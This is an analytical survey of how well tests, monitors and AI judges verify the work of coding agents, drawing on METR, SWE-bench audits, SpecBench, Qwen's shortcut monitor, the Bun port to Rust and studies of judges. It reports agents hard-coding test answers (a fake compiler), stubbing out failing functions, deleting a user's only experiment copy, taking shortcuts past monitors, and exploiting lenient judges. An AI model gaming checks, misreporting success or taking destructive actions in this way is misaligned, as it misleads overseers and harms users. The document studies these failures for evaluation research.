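METR's appendix uses the term "false positive rate" for the share of passing patches that maintainers merge. This is the tests' precision, with the maintainers' decisions as ground truth. A standard false positive rate would also have to count the bad patches that the tests rejected.

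Rearranging the odds formula shows what is missing:

false-positive rate = (1 − false-negative rate) × odds before / odds after

In METR's adjusted figures, 56 of every 100 attempts pass, and about 31 of those are acceptable and 25 are not, so the odds after acceptance are 31 to 25. The formula also requires the base success rate and the false-negative rate. Both can be calculated from these figures if we also know how many of the 44 failing patches a maintainer would have accepted.

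| Acceptable patches among the 44 that fail | Base success rate | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 6% | 37% |
| 9 | 40% | 23% | 42% |
| 15 | 46% | 33% | 46% |

METR's main analysis used the assumption in the first row. As a check, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on one issue, or 3.7%, which is close to the second row. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true share as high as 18%.

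The distinction matters most when someone applies the result to another agent. Suppose the grader accepts all good patches and 36% of bad ones, and a newer agent writes acceptable patches 90% of the time. The maintainers would then reject only about 4% of the patches that pass, although the tests are as lenient as before. The finding that half of passing patches are unmergeable describes those five models on those issues and should not be applied to a stronger agent.

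### Objections to the comparison

Maintainers judge whether they want to look after code for years, which is a higher standard than whether it works. A user who needs a script to run once may not care about naming conventions. The two estimates based on function alone, 11% and 20% of passing patches, are well below METR's 45%. The estimates cover different agents and issues, so the difference is only a rough measure of how much style matters, but it suggests that much of the gap between test graders and maintainers involves more than function.

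Under a looser criterion, METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points but remained large. Some of the disagreement therefore came from patches that needed only final details, and some from patches that were further from finished.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after receiving comments. An agent told to follow the project's conventions might fix many of the faults. METR therefore says that its results do not show a limit on what agents can do. This caveat matters less for a company that merges whatever passes the tests, because its agents would get no review comments either.

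The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little direct evidence about changes of several thousand lines. METR estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 50% time horizon fell from about 50 minutes with the test grader to about 8 minutes under the maintainers' stricter standard. Both estimates depend on extrapolation because SWE-bench tasks span a narrow range of lengths.

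Finally, the models date from 2024 and 2025. The Decoder reported a comment by METR researcher Joel Becker that even two- to tenfold gaps close quickly at the current pace. METR's data do not clearly show whether this gap is closing. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, and the difference was not statistically significant among models that were the best of their time. An online essay, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, interpreted the merge rates as flat. Five models are too few to determine whether a flat or a rising line fits better.

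That essay also observed that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Later work supports METR's general finding using other methods. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements from maintainers' reviews into executable tests, separate from the functional tests, and finds that many patches pass the functional tests but break the review requirements. For Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects wrote criteria for a mergeable change. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored a little over half on the benchmark's 150-task set. Neither SWE-Gate nor FrontierCode repeats METR's design, in which maintainers judged patches without knowing who had written them. FrontierCode's tasks are also harder, so its scores cannot show whether the gap has narrowed since 2025.

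### Correct patches that the tests reject

The tests that decide whether a patch fixes an issue usually come from the same pull request as the human fix. Their author wanted to confirm that one solution worked and had no reason to allow for others. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of them.

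In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One issue was a request for the code-checking tool pylint to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention. A working patch that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. For example, one pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues, but the agent received the text of only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

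OpenAI chose these problems because a model often failed them, and flawed tests are one cause of failure. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the 59.4% is therefore not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, since the 82 flawed problems make up that share even if the other 362 have no flaws. The research group Epoch AI had estimated the share of flawed tasks at between 5% and 10%.

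The false-negative rate of a flawed test depends partly on the agent's training data. An agent that saw the original fix in training can meet an arbitrary requirement that would block an equally good agent that hadn't seen it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required an unmentioned parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its reasoning the release in which the real project had added it.

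OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined the set's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the total. OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find faults that the filter had missed.

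The "broken" tasks include some whose tests rejected valid work and others whose tests checked so little that an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The best reported score on the public tasks was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

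The share of broken tasks is still not a false-negative rate, because an overly strict test wrongly rejects only patches that take a different route. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, came closer to measuring that rate by regrading actual failures. Two AI models first read each issue with its tests and flagged the task if both judged that a reasonable correct fix would fail. They flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro. On tasks with known labels, they caught 89% of those with overly strict tests, which came from Pro and from the SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified. They wrongly flagged 4% of the sound tasks, which all came from Verified.

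A model then loosened the excessive test requirements on the flagged Verified tasks. Of 2,186 patches from 30 leading submissions that had failed only the tests for the fix, 61% now passed. Any weaker test lets more patches through, so for comparison the model also had to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches for those tasks passed. Most of these passing patches came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the inspected patches missed a case related to the reported bug. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the 2,186 patches that are correct.

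Counting all the newly passing patches as correct would add a median of 45 tasks to each submission. These submissions pass roughly 75% of Verified, so about a third of their failed patches would be correct, as in the last row of the table above. METR's small check suggested a share of about 4%. The true share could lie almost anywhere between these figures, because they cover different agents and METR's is based on maintainers' judgments rather than loosened tests.

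Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, has published error rates for the graders of SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had an AI model judge the patches. According to VentureBeat, SWE-bench Pro's graders accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. It is unclear what these percentages are shares of. If 8.5% of all wrong patches pass, then 97% of the passing patches from an agent that is right 80% of the time are correct. If 8.5% of passing patches are wrong, 91.5% are correct.

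DeepSWE's near-zero rates look less reassuring in light of a different check. *Veritas* (2026) removed one block of changes at a time from DeepSWE's reference solutions and graded the incomplete patches. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still received full marks. The two results can both be right if agents rarely make those particular omissions, but an agent that learned to make them would pass.

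### When the ground truth is disputed

All these error rates depend on a judgment of which patches are correct, and people who look closely keep revising that judgment. *SWE-ABS* inspected its strengthened tests before using them and found that on 53 of the 500 tasks, some new tests were tied to the original fix. It repaired or removed those tests.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, took 90 patches to the web framework Django that had passed the Verified tests. The repaired SWE-ABS tests had classed 60 as wrong and 30 as correct. The authors and several AI agents rechecked these labels against written rules, changing eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. Under the revised labels, the same AI reviewer's false-positive rate fell from 55% to 47%, and its false-negative rate from 13% to 6%. More labels may be wrong, because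 an AI model judged that for 32 of the 55 patches still classed as wrong, the issue does not require what the failing test checks, though no person has confirmed that judgment.

A company that measures its confidence ceiling against such labels can get a figure that is too high or too low. Suppose the ground truth wrongly rejects a share n of correct outputs and wrongly accepts a share f of wrong ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the verifier under study, then

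measured precision = true precision × (1 − n) + (1 − true precision) × f

| True precision | Measured, if n = 10% and f = 20% | Measured, if n = 2% and f = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 69% |
| 70% | 69% | 81% |
| 90% | 83% | 92% |
| 99% | 89% | 97% |

Imperfect labels make a verifier's measured precision too high when the true odds of correctness are below f/n and too low when they are above it. With the error rates in the first measured column, a verifier with perfect precision would appear 90% precise, so nobody could confirm a 99% target without correcting for label errors. METR makes this kind of correction when it divides by 68%, which assumes that n is 32% and f is zero.

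The correction works only if someone knows n and f and the mistakes are unrelated. On SWE-bench, both the original tests and the strengthened ones derive from the same human fix. If that fix fails to handle a case, tests built from it are likely to omit that case too. The verifier and the ground truth then accept the same faulty patches, and the measured precision is too high by an amount that can't be calculated from average error rates.

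## Whole software systems built against a visible test suite

SWE-bench patches are small changes to programs that already work. An agent that runs for hours can write a whole program from a description, and the developer may have only a test suite to judge it by. The agent usually sees those tests, runs them after every change and keeps working until they pass. The agent therefore guides its work with the same tests the developer uses to decide whether to accept it.

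*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how misleading visible tests can be. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that each check one feature. A held-out set, which the agent never sees, tests the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. The reference solution passes both sets, so it is possible for one program to pass all the tests.

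The authors define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. Reward hacking is the usual term for raising a score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure.

One task is to build an SQL database, a program that stores tables and answers queries about them. SELECT picks columns, JOIN combines two tables, GROUP BY sorts rows into groups and HAVING filters the groups. The visible tests check each command separately. A held-out test might join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by department and keep only some of the groups. In one run, the agent wrote separate code for each command. Its program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the grouping code could not find columns that the join had added.

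### How the gap varies

The experiments covered about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all the runs passed almost every visible test, so the visible scores could not separate good programs from bad ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points across three search methods for controlling the run.

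The gap grew with the size of the reference solution. At the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, the gap rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so a developer can't predict the gap for a particular project from its size.

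Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout longer searches, and the largest gaps often widened in later steps, as agents added fixes for single features without repairing the structure that the features share.

The most extreme failure occurred on the C compiler task. An agent wrote a program that stored the expected answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method, AIDE, keeps the candidate with the best visible score, so it selected the program with the stored answers.

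### Gaming or lack of skill

A gap between visible and held-out test results shows that the program is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the agent gamed the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues argue that it does, because the held-out tests add no new requirements and a genuine solution would pass both sets. However, an honest programmer of limited skill would also leave a gap, because making features work together is harder than making each work alone. For example, four SQL commands form six pairs. If an agent gets each pair to work together 84% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass only 35% of the tests that combine all four, even if it never tries to game the visible tests.

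The paper's evidence mostly favours this explanation. The authors inspected programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare. They found that most failures resembled the SQL case, which they say is "not the agent deliberately reward hacking". Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if a lack of skill were the cause.

In another experiment, the authors added tests of combined features to the visible set. This should help an agent that could already implement the combinations but had no reason to. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which is consistent with the agent already having the skill, although harder visible tests can also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The authors concluded that some combinations are hard to implement.

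Tests that pass a broken database give the person who receives the program the wrong result, whether the agent cheated or wasn't able to write a better one. The cause does matter for the remedy, because monitoring an agent can stop it from cheating but won't improve its ability to write a database.

Part of the gap comes from what the visible tests leave out. On the C compiler task, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, while the visible tests check features such as arithmetic and pointers. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would score 20 points lower on the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues found nearly this pattern in a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for a different project, using a public collection of over 900 valid test programs. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests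 and 83.3% of the held-out ones, and almost all of the difference came from invalid programs. Half of the held-out tests came from the same public collection, so even 83.3% overstates how well the compiler does on tests it wasn't built against.

Code size is also a coarse measure of horizon, and in this benchmark other factors vary with it. Large tasks had about as many visible tests as small ones, so the tests covered a much smaller share of their code.

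| Size of reference solution | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 5 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1 |

The small tasks are mostly in Python and the large ones almost all in C, where memory mistakes are easier to make. Searches typically finished in two to four hours, which is little time to build an operating-system kernel. The gap could therefore have grown because of sparser tests, a harder language or limited time, as well as program length. A developer whose test suite grew with the program might see the gap grow less.

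All four authors work at Weco AI, and three of them also helped write AIDE, but AIDE's results were mixed. It had the best held-out scores with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode, and it selected the fake compiler. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so the way the gaps arise is a better guide to current agents than the size of the gaps.

### Why a measured false-positive rate stops holding

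When a developer measures a test suite's false-positive rate before relying on it, the result is an average over the kinds of wrong output the agent produced at the time. If the agent then learns which outputs pass, it will produce more of the wrong outputs that the tests miss, and the rate will go up even though the tests haven't changed.

A small example shows how fast this can happen. On a hard kind of task, 1% of an agent's outputs are correct. Another 1% are wrong but fit the tests so closely that they always pass. The other 98% are ordinary failures, of which 2% pass. The tests accept every correct output, and their false-positive rate is 3%. The developer then trains the agent to imitate its accepted outputs, and for simplicity the example assumes it does so perfectly.

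| Rounds of training | Base success rate | True false-positive rate | True precision | Precision predicted from the old 3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 35% | 49% | 92% |
| 2 | 49% | 96% | 50% | 97% |

After two rounds of training, only half of the accepted outputs are correct, but a developer who still trusted the original measurement would expect 97%. Training doubled precision but can't raise it further, because the tests accept both the correct outputs and the wrong ones closely fitted to the tests, and training preserves the one-to-one ratio between them.

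A search within one run can have this effect without any training, as the fake compiler shows, but resampling from a fixed agent does not. An earlier study by the same Weco AI team, reprinted in the appendix to *SpecBench*, tracked this drift on 43 tasks in which an agent tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The agent saw how fast its code ran in isolation, and the researchers also ran a hidden test that timed the code inside a full training run. The share of tasks where the code got faster in isolation but not in the full training run rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

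Some of those cases may be honest work, since speeding up a small part of a program may not noticeably speed up the whole. The researchers also had agents review their own history for signs of gaming. On the graphics tasks, this cut the rate from 78.5% to about 60% in two settings and had no effect in two others. On a second benchmark, the rate rose from 44% to 65% in one setting.

A developer can get a valid rate by measuring it again on the optimised agent's outputs, using tests that played no part in the optimisation. This works only until the results of those tests influence what the agent tries next, because the agent is then optimising for them too.

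### Monitoring how the agent passed

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) starts from the same problem. The team builds Alibaba's Qwen models and uses automatic verifiers to supply training rewards. It judges a verifier by three properties: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Scalability is whether the verifier is practical to run as often as training requires. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent it captures. Robustness is whether its verdicts remain reliable on unusual inputs and when an agent is learning to pass.

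The team argues that most verification methods achieve only two of three properties: speed, faithfulness to intent, and robustness. Tests are fast and fairly robust but check only a small part of the intent. AI judges are fast and capture more of the intent, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too slow. The team concludes that no fixed verifier will keep working as the agent improves, so developers have to keep updating the verifier.

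One of its experiments did this for repairs to existing software. Tests examine only the final code, so they can't show whether an agent worked out the repair or found the answer somewhere it wasn't supposed to look. The team added a monitor that examined the whole record of each run, including commands, files opened and network access, and reduced the reward when it found a known kind of shortcut. A separate AI reviewer regularly checked recent runs for new shortcuts, and the team added those it found to the monitor's list.

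The figures below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench for a model trained with and without the monitor.

| Share of runs | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the test results would have picked the model trained without the monitor, although the monitor flagged about 40% of that model's passing runs.

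The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% is less conclusive than it appears, because the same monitor that flagged the shortcuts had penalised them in training. A model that learned a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as clean. The previous example has the same problem, with tests in place of the monitor. An independent review of the "clean" runs would be stronger evidence.

The team credits the improvement to the monitor and a quality filter, an AI judge that removes training tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. But the table compares training with and without the monitor, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

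A flagged patch may still work perfectly if the agent found the published repair and copied it. But an agent can't copy a repair for a new bug that nobody has fixed yet, so a success rate that depends on copying is weak evidence of how well the agent will do on future work.

The Qwen Team also tried an AI evaluator for whole projects, where writing enough tests by hand is impractical. The evaluator turned the specification into a checklist, ran its own tests and scored the program. On 104 tasks with up to four candidate programs each, the evaluator with its best instructions chose the candidate that scored highest on the project's original tests 67% of the time, up from 58% with an earlier version. Problems the team had to correct included judging code without running it and repairing a program before grading it. Adding still more detailed rules reduced accuracy to 60%. The 67% result shows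 only some skill at ranking programs and doesn't establish that the top-ranked program is good enough to accept.

### Porting Bun to Rust

Verification is easier when the agent has to reproduce an existing program. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a case. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Sumner created it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and its users kept running into crashes and memory leaks. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Claude model for the port.

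Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 copies of Claude working at once translated it file by file, keeping its original structure. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others saw only the change and looked for reasons it was wrong. The port took 11 days from the start of work to the merge into the main codebase on 14 May 2026, and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

The main verifier was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could run on both the old and the new program. On Linux, it had about 60,600 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. That is over 110 tests per 1,000 lines of the original, compared with about one for the large SpecBench tasks, although tests vary too much in size for an exact comparison. When the tests left a question open, a reviewer could look up what the original code did, which is impossible when an agent builds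 a new database from a description.

The agents could still take shortcuts when the check was weaker. When Sumner asked them to make all the code compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He noticed and told the AI reviewers to reject workarounds that needed long explanations. The agents also later had to pass the full test suite, which was much harder to do with empty functions.

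Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six supported platforms. He also confirmed that the tests were actually running and read much of the new code alongside the old. Before the port, his team had already been fuzzing Bun's runtime functions, feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to provoke failures. After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and added round-the-clock fuzzing of every parser. By July, 100 billion parser runs had led to around 15 proposed fixes.

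By then the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, features that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that checked an assumption also performed a necessary update. Zig ran that line in every build, but Rust left it out of release builds, so the feature worked for developers and failed for users. Another came from a placeholder number that nobody had replaced. It reduced the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

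By the strict definition, the test suite produced a false positive, because it accepted a program with at least 19 faults. But nearly every large program has bugs, so knowing how many there are and how serious they might be is more useful to a buyer than a verdict of "correct" or "wrong". Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes, but the 19 regressions are only those people found in the first eight weeks.

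Sumner reports that the team skipped or deleted none of the tests, but Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch trade-press article from May, mentions critics who said that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both claims could be true, because a test can be edited without being skipped or deleted. An edit can also be legitimate. For example, one old test expected an error when Bun read a very deeply nested file, and it failed because the new version used less memory and read the file successfully. Someone would have to review each edited test to settle the dispute.

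Outside users provide some evidence that the port works. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, repeated a known memory-leak test on both versions. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled the company's earlier failures "perfectly". Anthropic began shipping the port inside Claude Code, its coding agent, in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. These reports show that the new version can handle real workloads, but users may not notice rare faults.

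The stable release came on 20 August, more than three months after the full test suite had passed. At the merge, Sumner was confident enough to commit to the port but not to release it. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen criticised the repeated delays and pointed to more than 5,000 open pull requests and a month in which bots made most of the commits. It is unclear how much of the later work people were checking.

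*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3. Bun's release notes for version 1.4.1 list another 202, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported 166 more on 10 October. These totals don't separate faults introduced by the port from older bugs, so they can't be used to update the count of 19.

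## AI models as judges of long agent runs

In the Bun port, AI reviewers read every change, but the decision to merge depended on a huge test suite. Many long tasks have no comparable test suite. For example, no set of tests can show whether a market analysis draws the right conclusions from the right documents. Developers therefore often ask a second language model, called an AI judge, whether the work is good enough.

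### What a judge sees and decides

A judge's prompt contains the task's specification, some evidence about the run and instructions for the verdict. The evidence may be only the final output, or it may also include the full record of the run, with the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. Some judges can also open source files and redo calculations in the agent's working environment.

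The final output may not show what happened during the run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the build passed its outcome check and the run counted as solved. The full record shows such damage, but it can be hundreds of steps long and contains the agent's own claims of success, which a careless judge may repeat. A judge with access to the environment can test those claims, but this requires a second investigation.

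Judges also have different tasks. Some accept or reject a single run, which requires an absolute standard. Others only have to compare several runs and pick the best. A third kind looks for the step where a run first went wrong, so that the agent or a person can repair it.

### Judges that accept half of the failing work

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided each task among three AI agents and used access controls to keep their roles separate. A planner read the full requirements, an executor wrote and ran the code, and a judge decided whether the result met the requirements. The judge could read the requirements, the files and the executor's test logs, but could not run anything. A script with fixed checks provided the ground truth, and work counted as correct only if it passed every check.

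Three small commercial models filled the roles in every combination, and each combination ran three times on each of 25 tasks, for 2,025 runs. The judge gave a verdict in 1,083 of them. It accepted 384 of the 778 failing outputs (a false-positive rate of 49.4%) and rejected 20 of the 305 passing ones (a false-negative rate of 6.6%).

| Judge | Verdicts | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Precision in the experiment | Precision from a 50% base |
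|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 36% | 3% | 43% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 60% | 0% | 41% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 199 | 77% | 19% | 45% | 51% |
| All three | 1,083 | 49.4% | 6.6% | 43% | 65% |

The last column shows the result of the odds formula for an agent that is right half the time. The pooled rates multiply the odds by 0.934/0.494, or about 1.9, so a "pass" raises the probability that the work is correct from 50% to only 65%. Acceptance by Gemini 3 Flash is almost no evidence that the work is correct. That model had the highest precision in the experiment only because 43% of the outputs it judged were correct, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

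A second judge with the same rates would raise precision to 78% if its errors were independent of the first judge's. Precision would be 74% if the two judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.3 both among correct outputs and among wrong ones, and 70% if the correlation were 0.6. Even with independent errors, reaching 99% precision would take eight such judges, and together they would reject 42% of the correct outputs.

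The other 942 runs have no valid verdict because of timeouts, software errors or an unfinished turn by the judge. Verdicts were missing in 18% of the runs that GPT-5.4 Mini judged, 51% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 71% for Gemini 3 Flash. Kim and colleagues calculate that treating missing verdicts as rejections would lower the false-positive rate to 22.3%, assuming the work in all 942 runs was failing. However, the judges would still accept the same 669 outputs, 57% of which are wrong.

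The researchers read the cases where judges had wrongly accepted the work. Some judges, most often Claude Haiku 4.5, had approved it without opening the evidence. Others, most often Gemini 3 Flash, had repeated the executor's claim that it was finished. Judges' objections could also make the results worse. In a separate experiment on 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the judge raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. On one Django bug, the judge asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke an existing test while adding it.

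The checking script may be too strict. On a subset of tasks that the researchers had audited, the false-positive rate was lower but still high, at 38.7%. In part of that audit, the same three models judged 285 runs using the requirements, a summary of the files and the team judge's verdict. How well the models agreed with one another depended heavily on whether the prompt also included the script's verdict. Their kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.74 with the script's verdict and 0.07 without it.

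In the version without the script's verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 11% of the runs and agreed with the script on 82%. A judge that rejected every run would have agreed on 86%. Haiku therefore accepted under 10% of the failing runs and rejected about three quarters of the passing ones. As a team's judge, it had accepted 60% of the failing runs and rejected none of the passing ones. The two sets of runs differ, but a reversal this large suggests that a company should measure a judge in the exact setting where the judge will be used.

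Human judges were not obviously stricter than AI judges. In a pilot with 11 human teams, the judge accepted every team's work, but none of it passed all the script's checks. The researchers could not fully reproduce one of those checks afterwards, so some of the work may have been correct.

### How widely error rates vary

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the verifiers that developers use to train language models. Most of these studies concern single answers, which are easier to judge than long runs. The table combines some of the rates from this review with those from TeamBench.

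| What the judge checked | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Precision from a 50% base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers, with artificially corrupted wrong ones (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 97% |
| Criteria for medical answers (a weak judge) | 10.3% | 6.8% | 90% |
| Criteria for science answers (a weak judge) | 19.8% | 4.4% | 83% |
| Answers to the MATH-500 problems (a language model) | 33.6% | 16.2% | 71% |
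| Team coding tasks (TeamBench) | 49.4% | 6.6% | 65% |

The judge that rejects the most correct answers has the highest precision, because it accepts few wrong ones. But artificial errors may be easier to spot than errors a model makes naturally. Also, the ground truth for the medical and science criteria came from a panel of AI models.

These rates can worsen quickly when the input changes. Researchers found that AI judges could accept a single symbol or a generic opening such as "Thought Process:" as a correct answer. The average false-positive rate on such responses was 81% for Llama-3-70B, 67% for Qwen2.5-72B and 15% for GPT-4o. In one study, 94% of a model's outputs ended up as "Thought Process:" after it was trained against a vulnerable judge.

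A stronger generator can have a similar effect without any trick. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge with no reference answers whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the generator improved. The judge also rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. A company that measures a judge on easy tasks can therefore expect it to lose both precision and coverage on hard ones.

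### Finding the first mistake

A judge that reads a long run step by step has more chances to notice a fault than one that reads only the result. Rahman and colleagues used Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 recorded runs, to test how well judges find faults this way. The runs come from SWE-bench, TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) and BixBench (analysis of biological data). The paper describes them as 20 to 200 steps long, although the BixBench runs average only 10.

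Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Some runs contain no mistake.

Six leading models then had to identify the first mistake. On the software tasks, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the exact step in 26.8% of the runs that contained a mistake, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7.2%. The best result was 32.3% on the command-line tasks and 63.2% on the much shorter science runs. Judges were often close, and GPT-5.5's score on the software tasks rose from 22% to 49% when any step within three of the correct one counted. According to the paper, longer runs are also harder within each domain, but it has a placeholder in place of the supporting figure.

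An early mistake matters because errors cluster. In software runs, 3% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong step. In command-line runs, the figures were 5% and 58%. The last step often doesn't show that a run has failed, since annotators labelled it correct in 84% of the failed software and command-line runs.

Judges also had to decide whether a run contained any mistake. A run with a mistake counts as positive, so recall is the share of such runs that the judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake. The last two columns give the false-positive and false-negative rates for someone deciding which work to accept, calculated from these figures and the number of runs of each kind.

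| Domain and judge | Precision of flags | Recall of mistakes | Runs with a mistake accepted | Runs without a mistake rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, GPT-5.5 | 61% | 82% | 18% | 55% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 71% | 29% | 48% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 32% | 68% | 17% |
| Command line, GPT-5.5 | 79% | 98% | 2% | 80% |
| Command line, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 97% | 3% | 70% |
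| Command line, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 92% | 8% | 51% |
| Science, GPT-5.5 | 81% | 79% | 21% | 11% |
| Science, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 82% | 18% | 23% |
| Science, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 42% | 0% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. They measure detection by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall, and the best scores were 70% on software, 88% on the command line and 80% on science. But so many of the runs contain mistakes that a judge flagging every run would have scored 68%, 86% and 54%. Only the science results are clearly better by this measure.

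The table also shows that AI judges can be too strict. On command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 accepted almost no runs with mistakes, but it rejected four out of five runs without any. If half of all runs had no mistakes, 90% of the runs it accepted would be mistake-free. On software tasks, under the same assumption, this share would be 72% for GPT-5.5 and 55% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These percentages are the share of accepted runs without mistakes, not the share with a correct result. Software agents solved the task in 72% of the runs in which they made a mistake, often because a failing test alerted them to the mistake. A user who cares only about the finished code might be right to accept such a run.

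### Choosing the best of several runs

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, Scout, on 1,904 labelled runs from software and command-line work. Scout has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The researchers first trained it to imitate written analyses whose verdicts matched the human labels, then had it write its own analyses and rewarded it for correct verdicts.

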